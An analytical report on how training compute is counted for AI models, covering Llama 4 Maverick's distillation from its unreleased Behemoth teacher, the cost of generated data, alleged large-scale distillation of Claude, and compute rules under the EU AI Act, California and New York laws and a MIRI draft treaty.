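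Meta says codistillation covered most of Maverick's training data. For text that Behemoth had not already processed, Meta ran separate forward passes through Behemoth. It doesn't say how much text that was, but each trillion tokens would have taken 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of Maverick's own training compute.

The hours on the model card almost certainly exclude the computation done by Behemoth, the teacher model. At Behemoth's reported speed, a full pass over Maverick's data would have taken 9 million chip-hours, nearly four times the 2.38 million the card lists for Maverick. The listed hours imply 26% utilisation for Maverick's own operations, which is slightly low for a large run but not low enough to suggest that they include the teacher's computation.

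#### How much the teacher contributed

Before post-training, Maverick scored 85.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 61.2 on a mathematics test. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B scored 85.2 and 53.5, and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Maverick did at least as well on both tests with about a seventeenth of the final-run compute.

Distillation alone can't explain Maverick's results. Unlike Llama 3.1 405B, Maverick is a mixture of experts, and Meta had also improved its data. Scout took almost twice as much compute as Maverick and scored only 79.6 and 50.3, but this doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because Scout has about a quarter of Maverick's total parameters and may also have been a student. The announcement's summary and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's statements, credit Behemoth for both models, while the announcement's technical section mentions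 only Maverick. A proper comparison would need a version of Maverick trained without a teacher, which Meta hasn't published.

#### What became of Behemoth

Meta's *Llama 4* download page offers Scout and Maverick, but not Behemoth, Maverick's teacher model. According to *Llama 4*, a page of notes on a commentator's own website, Meta aborted Behemoth before release because it performed poorly, although the company had announced that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. A single commentator's notes are weak evidence of Meta's reason. If the account is right, Meta successfully used Behemoth to teach Maverick even though Behemoth performed too poorly to release.

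If Behemoth's training is the only compute counted outside the final runs, the two released models together have a multiplier of 9 and a hidden share of 89%. Including experiments would raise both figures. An analyst with Maverick's weights and a perfect method for recovering its token count would still arrive at 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which covers only Maverick's final run.

Outsiders know Behemoth's size because Meta chose to announce it. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives Meta no credit in its *Meta Transparency Report* for reporting either final-run compute or compute including experiments. The graders cite the same 7.38 million hours under both headings. Meta also disclosed none of its main sources of synthetic data.

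### The cost of generated text

When a teacher writes text for a student, the compute depends on the teacher's size, the length of the finished dataset and how much the developer threw away:

cost = 2 × N(teacher) × tokens kept ÷ fraction kept

The formula leaves out the compute used for attention and for processing prompts. Under the EU AI Act, synthetic data generation counts towards training compute, so some developers have to do this calculation.

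One pass of training on the same tokens takes 6 × N(student) × tokens kept. Dividing the first cost by the second removes the length of the dataset:

generation ÷ training = N(teacher) ÷ (3 × N(student) × fraction kept)

| Teacher (active parameters) | Student | Ratio if the developer keeps everything | Ratio if it keeps a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion) | 32 billion | 0.4 | 1.5 |
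| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion) | 1.5 billion | 8 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (22 billion) | 14 billion | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (22 billion) | 0.5 billion | 15 | 59 |

The smaller the student, the larger the teacher's share of the compute. The lower two rows use the models in *Scale or Reason?*. Boizard and colleagues had the Qwen3 teacher answer each prompt twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off, and trained students of five sizes on the answers. Students trained on the reasoning answers, which were 5–20 times longer, usually did better than students of the same size trained on the short ones. But for the same training compute, a larger student trained on short answers generally did as well or better.

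Their compute figures include training and using the student but omit the compute the teacher used to write the data. Adding it would strengthen their case for short answers, because the teacher also takes several times longer to write a reasoning dataset. But all five students trained on the same dataset. The students have 26 billion parameters in total, so writing the data took a little over a quarter as much compute as training all of them on it once.

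The fraction kept should be measured in tokens, because counting answers can overstate it. Boizard and colleagues found that their student models' wrong answers were 1.5–2 times as long as the correct ones. If a teacher's wrong answers are also longer by that much and half its answers are wrong, a developer that keeps every correct answer may keep only a third of the tokens.

#### OpenR1-Math: a dataset with its chip-hours

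Hugging Face published enough detail about OpenR1-Math-220k, a dataset it released in February 2025, to estimate the compute used to generate it. It ran DeepSeek-R1 on its own cluster of 512 H100s and generated two solutions to each of 400,000 mathematics problems. About 220,000 problems had a correct solution and stayed in the dataset. Each chip produced about 15 solutions an hour at first, and 25 after the team changed its software. The 800,000 solutions therefore took between 32,000 and 53,000 chip-hours, which would cost $64,000 to $107,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

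The team capped solutions at 16,000 tokens. Even if every solution had reached the cap, the total would be 12.8 billion tokens and 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same chip-hours at peak speed could have delivered over a hundred times that compute, so utilisation was below 1%. Generating text one token at a time leaves a chip idle while data arrives from memory, and R1 was new and hard to run efficiently.

DeepSeek used far fewer chip-hours per answer with models of the same size. It reported 5,000 chip-hours for generating R1's 805,000 fine-tuning examples. That count excludes discarded answers, so DeepSeek generated at least as many answers as Hugging Face with a sixth of the chip-hours or less. An inspector who saw only chip-hours would have ranked the two jobs wrongly by size, or at least greatly overestimated the difference between them.

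For most single datasets, both figures are small next to pre-training, but they can be large when a developer generates data on the scale of a training corpus. Morrison and colleagues' totals for Olmo 3 imply about 4.8 million hours of data generation on AMD processors, over three times the H100 hours of all its final runs.

### Teachers that belong to another company

DeepSeek released six small models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It built each one on a base model from Alibaba or Meta, so each combines compute from two companies. Alibaba's pre-training of the base model for the 32-billion-parameter student took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek's pre-training of the teacher took about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

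In that case, DeepSeek published the teacher and named the students. Anthropic alleges that other developers have secretly used its Claude models as teachers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the developer was after |
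|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and use of tools |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which makes Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. It also says that developers use Claude to collect tasks for reinforcement learning. Neither use is distillation in the usual sense. A student model trained on such tasks generates its own answers, so it may never imitate Claude's.

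Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and reports from industry partners, not by examining their models. For MiniMax, it also matched the timing to the company's public plans, and it says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Records like these could settle the matter, but Anthropic holds them. It competes with all three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, so its account deserves some caution.

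None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Anthropic has since made a larger accusation against Alibaba, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew a fuller reply. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee answered that Fable had come out only about 15 days before K3, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Chinese news item).

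That is a good argument against Fable having shaped K3's pre-training. It is weaker against a late round of fine-tuning, because R1's post-training took about 80 hours on 512 chips, and it doesn't apply to the use of earlier Claude models. But the burden of proof lies with the accusers, and Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who point to a lack of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later mentioned one illicit distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

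China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless and said many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

#### How much compute changes hands

The exchanges probably took little compute. Anthropic publishes neither Claude's size nor the length of the exchanges, but if the model had 100 billion active parameters and each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, 16.5 million exchanges would take about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or half a per cent of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. A distiller saves compute by not having to repeat the research and training that made Claude's answers good.

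Even the small part is easy to miss. Anthropic counts running Claude for a disguised customer as inference, not R&D. The distiller pays a fee, often to a reseller, and doesn't use its own chips for this work, so the compute appears in neither company's development total.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from American teacher models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

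The effects of losing access to a teacher give some idea of its value. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, distillation had been saving Z.ai work that it couldn't quickly do with its own compute. But Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and one anonymous source isn't enough to establish how much of the delay came from losing a teacher.

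### What tests for distillation can find

Researchers have had some success in identifying teacher models. In 2025 Wadhwa and colleagues trained small student models on text from several known teachers, then tried to match each student to its teacher. Shared phrases were unreliable, but the students reproduced their teachers' grammatical patterns, such as common sequences of parts of speech, and these identified the teacher better than chance. Lee and colleagues, also in 2025, measured how closely models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o and tested whether misleading prompts could make models give another company's name as their own. Both signs are ambiguous, because web pages now contain a lot of chatbot text that any developer might collect by accident.

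The most accurate test so far is Rawat and colleagues' comparison of a student with its own earlier checkpoint. If a test identifies the teacher as a documented model, an analyst can look up the teacher's compute. For a student matched to R1, for example, the analyst can use DeepSeek's published figures for V3. A match to Claude wouldn't provide a compute figure, because Anthropic hasn't published the inputs needed to calculate one. Behemoth couldn't be a candidate, since nobody outside Meta can query it.

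Companies that run teacher models are better placed to estimate the compute used to generate a student's training text. Anthropic, for example, knows its model's size, and its logs contain the number and length of exchanges. When text distillation happens through a commercial service, the seller's records are therefore the best evidence of compute that the student's weights don't show.

### Whose compute it is

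Maverick's training compute can be almost anything between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on how much of the compute used to train Behemoth, its unreleased teacher, is included.

| What counts towards Maverick | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Its own pre-training | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus Behemoth's forward passes on new text, if that was 10% of the data | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus a forward pass of Behemoth over all the data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
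| Its own pre-training, plus half of Behemoth's (the other half going to Scout) | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Its own pre-training, plus all of Behemoth's | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |

The argument for counting all of a teacher's compute toward each student is that regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability, and a distilled model is more capable than its own final run would suggest. Leaving the teacher out also gives developers a reason to shift compute into models they never release. Meta had ordinary engineering reasons for distilling Maverick from an unreleased teacher, but from outside, the result looks the same as if it had done so to lower the compute count.

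However, adding a teacher's full compute to each student's total counts the same compute repeatedly, as happens with shared experiments. This would count V3's pre-training six times across R1's six official students, for a total of 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not including the many models that other developers have trained on R1's answers.

Counting all of a teacher's compute toward its student also doesn't account for how much the student learned. In one project in the Reuters review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, expanded them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Pre-training that model took up to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1 would make the total six times as large, even though the dataset was small enough for a few people to read in a month or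 two.

Counting all of a teacher's compute toward its student is also often impossible. The Shanghai researchers had no way of knowing o1's compute, so a law requiring them to report it would force them to guess. There is also no natural point at which to stop counting. Llama 4's licence allows developers to train other models on its output, so the total for a model trained on Maverick's output would have to include Behemoth's compute too.

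Counting only the teacher's forward passes toward a student's compute avoids double counting, since each pass is run for a particular student, and developers can log those passes. But codistillation would have let Meta take Maverick's targets from passes Behemoth was making anyway. This would have cut the teacher compute counted toward Maverick from 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a fraction of that, with no obvious loss in what Maverick learned. The rule would therefore give developers an incentive to train teacher and student together.

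Casper and colleagues propose exempting openly available resources. Behemoth's compute would then count, because Meta kept the model private, but R1's would not count towards another developer's student, because anyone can download R1. This seems sensible for small developers, who would otherwise have to count the compute of companies they have no connection with. However, publishing a teacher's weights would remove its compute from the count of every later student.

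Applying the limit to developers instead of models removes much of the difficulty, because each operation then counts once, for whoever ran it. Behemoth's 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward Meta's total however many students it had, and V3's compute counts toward DeepSeek's. This method requires Meta's records, since Behemoth's compute can't be measured from the released weights, and it misses a teacher trained by a company the limit doesn't cover. A cap on single runs has no equally simple solution. It must either treat a teacher and its students as one run, which raises the allocation problems above, or accept that a model trained within the limit may get much of its ability from a model that exceeded it.

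## The EU AI Act's rules on which compute counts

Training compute has legal consequences under the EU AI Act, so someone has to decide which development compute counts toward the total. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The threshold applies to each model separately, not to a developer's total compute.

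Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, loosely describes the total as covering computation used across "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Read literally, that could include ablations, since developers run them to make a model better.

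The European Commission set out a narrower reading in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the annex lists exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The ledger under the guidelines

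| Ledger entry | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training | Yes |
| Final post-training, with its rollouts | Yes for the weight updates. Rollouts almost certainly count as private synthetic data, though the annex doesn't name them |
| Weights merged into the model or used as its starting point | Yes, including the compute that trained them |
| Ablations and scaling experiments | No |
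| Failed, restarted or abandoned runs | Not named; probably no, unless the final model keeps some of their weights |
| Teacher models | No for their training; unclear for their forward passes |
| Synthetic-data generation | Yes if the data is private, including discarded samples; no if it is public or comes from a failed experiment |
| Auxiliary models such as reward models | No for their training; the annex doesn't mention the compute they use to score answers |
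| Models never released | No, unless the final model inherits their weights or trains on their private data |
| AI agents used for research | Not named |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |

The rule on synthetic data also covers samples that the developer discards. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

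Compute used in failed experiments doesn't count. If a developer generates 100 samples and discards them all as useless, it counts none of the compute used to generate them, but if it keeps even one, it counts the compute for all 100. The annex doesn't define an experiment, so a developer whose data is mostly bad has a reason to generate it in many small batches and call the worst ones failed experiments.

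Counting the compute used to generate data matters most when a model learns from its own output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

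The multiplier for Apertus 1.5 depended on whether its final run included the training of version 1.0. Under the guidelines' rule on inherited weights, it does. For the 70-billion-parameter model, training version 1.0 took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and continued pre-training took about 8 × 10²³, for a total of about 7.6 × 10²⁴. That is below the threshold, not counting any compute used to generate private synthetic data.

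Erben and colleagues had suggested letting developers that build a mixture of experts from several finished models count only the largest one. Under this more lenient rule, ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the guidelines add them up to 9 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use their rule to hide compute.

One exclusion covers calculations repeated to save memory. Developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again for the backward pass. Recomputing all of them adds 2ND operations to the usual 6ND, so the chips perform a third more operations than the developer has to count.

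### "Lessons learnt by humans"

The largest exclusion is for compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The European Commission's examples are failed experiments with synthetic data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. In the projects with published records, this excludes most of the development compute used outside the final run.

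The guidelines state the criterion with little justification. The idea seems to be that a model's total should include operations that contributed to its weights or training data, and exclude those that only changed what researchers knew. Erben and colleagues give a fuller reason for excluding discarded branches. They argue that these experiments, much like earlier published research, advance the field more than they advance any one model.

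The argument for leaving research compute out of the count is reasonable. Suppose one developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP finding a training recipe and a second developer copies it exactly. The two finished models are equally capable and risky, but a count that included research would put only the first over the threshold. Leaving research out also avoids having to divide the compute from shared experiments between models.

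On the other hand, the threshold uses compute as a stand-in for capability, and research lets developers get more capability from the same compute. The more compute they use for research, the less reliably the counted compute indicates the model's capability. Adding research compute to the total wouldn't fix this, because the second developer benefits from research it didn't do. Adjusting the threshold as methods improve is a better remedy.

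The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rule on discarded samples. If a developer trains four versions of a model at once, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, and keeps the best, it needs all four runs to identify that version, just as it needs all 100 samples to identify the best 10. Yet the annex appears to exempt the other three runs if the developer learned from them only which setting worked.

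Read literally, the word "humans" also makes the count depend on whether a person reads the results. A program might test 500 mixtures of training text and pass the best one to the final run without anyone looking at the results. No human has learnt anything, so the exemption doesn't apply and the general rule would count all 500 tests. None of them would count if a researcher read the same results and chose the same mixture. AI agents that design experiments and revise training recipes raise the same question on a larger scale. The Commission probably didn't intend this distinction, and it says that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

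Because of these exclusions, two developers can use the same amount of development compute and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In this invented example, each uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Compute, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Private synthetic data | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Training a teacher model | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ablations, failed runs and reward models | 2.7 | 2.2 |
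| All development compute | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Compute that counts | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Developer A has to notify the Commission and developer B doesn't, although B's model learned from a larger teacher and may be just as capable. The uncounted compute can be larger than in this example. If total development compute were 5.6 times that of the final run, as it was for Olmo 3, a model with a final run just under the threshold would have taken nearly 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to develop.

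In such cases, the Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if its compute is below the threshold. A panel of independent experts can prompt this by issuing an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. But someone first has to notice that the model is unusually capable, and the point of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training begins.

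### Maverick and its teacher's forward passes

The guidelines don't count the training of parent models used in distillation, and this gap can make a large difference. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, it excludes the estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train its teacher model, Behemoth. Only Maverick's own 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts, which is less than a quarter of the threshold.

The rules are less clear about the forward passes in which Behemoth produced Maverick's training targets. If Behemoth had generated private text for Maverick, those passes would count as synthetic data generation. Instead, it supplied probabilities for existing text, and the annex doesn't specify whether these are synthetic data. The general rule suggests that the passes should count, since they contributed to Maverick's capabilities.

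Codistillation makes the question harder because most of Maverick's targets came from forward passes that Behemoth needed for its own training anyway. Those passes were therefore part of both training a parent model, which doesn't count, and generating the student's targets, which may count.

| Which of Behemoth's forward passes count | Maverick's total (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Below the threshold |
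| Only separate passes, if they covered up to half the data | Up to 8.6 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| All passes that supplied targets, if they covered all the data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The middle row follows from Meta's statement that codistillation covered most of the data, so less than half was left for separate passes. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so Meta has had little need to settle the question for Maverick.

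Erben and colleagues would count the forward passes a teacher model runs to provide probabilities, but not the teacher's training. They argue that such signals depend on the current state of the model being trained and are hard to reuse. This reasoning doesn't fit ordinary distillation well, because a finished teacher gives the same probabilities for a fixed text whichever student uses them.

Meta might also have obligations for Behemoth itself, since the model's estimated compute is five times the threshold. Meta never released Behemoth, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply to models that companies keep in-house. If so, the Act could cover a large in-house teacher model directly, without adding its compute to each student's total.

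### How the Commission can check a figure

Developers plan their use of chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. If it is under the threshold, they should keep monitoring their compute in case later work pushes the model over it.

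Developers may choose their own method of estimating compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, and any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ could belong to a model over the 10²⁵ threshold. This margin is small compared with the sevenfold difference between the lowest and highest readings for Maverick.

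The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also require developers to hand over documents and information.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both an operation count and a hardware estimate, so that the Commission can compare them. In 23 cases where both were available, the two figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a breach. That would catch a careless false report, but they concede that comparing disclosures can't expose deliberate fraud without access to the hardware. Energy records provide a third estimate, although these also come from the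 developer.

Cloud companies have records, outside the developer's control, of how many chips a customer rented and for how long. These give an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used. They are less useful when the developer owns its data centres or splits the work between several suppliers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need voluntary disclosure or help from other governments.

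Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could catch developers who understate a run's compute, but it would also flag honest developers who used better methods or, as with Maverick, a larger teacher model.

Outside groups doubt that the Commission can check these figures yet. In an open letter to EU leaders, they point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and call for the capacity to verify claims such as compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents, but the reported questions don't concern training compute.

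#### Why synthetic data is hard to verify

Erben and colleagues recommend excluding synthetic data generation from the compute count, though they acknowledge that recital 111 mentions it. They argue that a generated dataset resembles one written by people, since a developer can store it, reuse it and train unrelated models on it. The compute used per sample kept also varies widely, because one developer may keep one answer in ten while another keeps one in a hundred. A dataset may also draw on models whose size only their developers know. UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers used in preference tuning, came from 17 models, many of them closed.

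The Commission followed the recital and counted private data. This closes a loophole, because a developer could otherwise move much of its computation from training into data generation. But it requires some developers to estimate things they can't measure. A developer that buys a private dataset may not know how many samples the seller discarded, and one that collects answers from a commercial model usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has.

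Compute used to generate public data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other text on the internet. If a developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate a dataset, that compute therefore counts toward the total only if the dataset stays private. The annex doesn't say whether the data must be public before training starts.

### What an analyst could contest from the weights

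An analyst could challenge the pre-training compute reported for a released model, but could rarely disprove it. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an ordinary model with 400 billion parameters. Dividing by six times the parameter count gives 3.75 trillion training tokens, about a quarter of what Meta used for its similarly sized Llama 3.1 405B. That gap would justify asking for the training logs, but the developer might really have trained on that little text.

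A developer's claims about inherited weights are easier to contest. If a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch, comparing it with published models may show that it started from one of them. The analyst can then add the earlier model's compute, if that model's developer has disclosed it. This doesn't work when the starting model is private.

Analysts would find it nearly impossible to contest a developer's compute figures for private synthetic data and rollouts by examining the released model, because both leave so little trace in the weights. The guidelines exclude research compute, which brings the legal total closer to what an analyst can estimate, but a developer that relies heavily on generated data can still have a large counted total that outsiders can't see.

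### Pressure to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ would include older models that probably don't pose systemic risk, and regulators have limited capacity to evaluate them. Experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also called for an increase, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). MLex also reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

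The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

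The compute threshold appears to remain at 10²⁵ after the EU amended the Act in May 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, summarises the amendments as addressing missing standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, and doesn't mention the threshold. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the July 2025 text.

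Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would make the uncertainty about Maverick's total compute irrelevant, because even the highest estimate is far below that. The same uncertainty would then affect larger student models trained with larger teachers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

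SB 53 is clearer than the EU guidelines about reinforcement learning, which it names, but it doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples or teacher models. A developer could reasonably leave out the compute used to generate a dataset before training, even if the data is private. Research experiments also seem to fall outside the total, though the statute doesn't list exclusions as the EU does.

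The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 treated distillation differently. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The law could therefore cover a model because of the teacher it was distilled from, without anyone adding the teacher's compute to its total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the current definition may differ from the June wording.

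The June version would not have covered Maverick because the estimated compute of its teacher model, Behemoth, was below 10²⁶. Even if the teacher had been larger, coverage would have depended on the hourly price of chips. Maverick's 2.38 million chip-hours cost $4.8 million at $2 an hour, just under the cost limit, and $6 million at $2.50, which is over it.

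## A draft treaty that caps single training runs

The EU and California attach duties to large training runs, but neither forbids them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, wants governments to go further. In November 2025 its researchers published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate inspections and adjust the rules. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist and describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

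The central rule is a compute cap on single runs.

| Training run | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | About a week on 16 H100s |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' approval, approved techniques only | SmolLM3's main run, 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Llama 4 Maverick, 2.2 × 10²⁴; DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | 3% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training |

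For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could make exceptions to the limits for uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft treaty limits post-training because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of those models have published weights that nobody can recall. Any further training of those models counts as post-training. A limit of 10²³ FLOP still allows substantial post-training. Inspectors could have approved R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which turned DeepSeek-V3's base model into a reasoning model, because it took at most 7.8 × 10²² FLOP by the operation count.

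A run at the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could also produce a substantial model. It could train a model with 13 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek's V4-Flash, on 12.8 trillion tokens, 40% as many as DeepSeek used.

### What counts as one run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, through gradients or another search or learning method. Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate, rather than values the model learns.

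The example of hyperparameter searches brings some research compute under the cap. If a developer trains 500 small models to find the best learning rate, the whole search would count as one run. But the draft doesn't define "large-scale" or specify where one search ends and the next begins. StepFun's Step Law study of learning rates and batch sizes used nearly a million chip-hours, or about 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation. The study would be right at the limit for banned runs if it counted as one search. If its 3,700 runs counted separately, they would average less than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, far below the reporting threshold.

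Ordinary ablations fit the definition less well, because most test one change to the recipe and don't search over settings. Each ablation trains a different model, so each most naturally counts as a separate run. Hugging Face's ablations for SmolLM3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP each, and the draft doesn't limit how many such runs a developer can do.

Generating text with a finished model doesn't update any parameters, so it isn't a training run under the draft treaty's definition. Rollouts during reinforcement learning probably count, because the definition names reinforcement learning. If a developer generates answers first and fine-tunes on them later, only the fine-tuning counts. The EU guidelines would count the generation of private data in both cases.

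Training a new teacher model would count as a separate run, also capped at 10²⁴ FLOP, which rules out another Behemoth. But Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing models, and those could serve as teachers. Suppose an existing model with Behemoth's 288 billion active parameters generated all 12.8 trillion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model above. Generating them would take 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than seven times the limit, and none of it would count towards the student's run.

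### The substitution argument

A cap on single runs gives developers a reason to shift compute into better training recipes, data and teacher models, which all raise what a permitted run can achieve. Behemoth's pre-training compute would cover 52 runs at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, or 5,200 experiments of 10²² FLOP that need no approval. Companies wouldn't have to reorganise much, since most of their R&D compute already goes to work outside the final runs.

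If research makes training g times as efficient, a run at the cap achieves what used to take g × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the same gain repeats every year, then after t years

equivalent compute = gᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Yearly gain (g) | Run at the cap after one year | After three years | Time to match Behemoth's 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
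| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1.7 years |
| 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 years |

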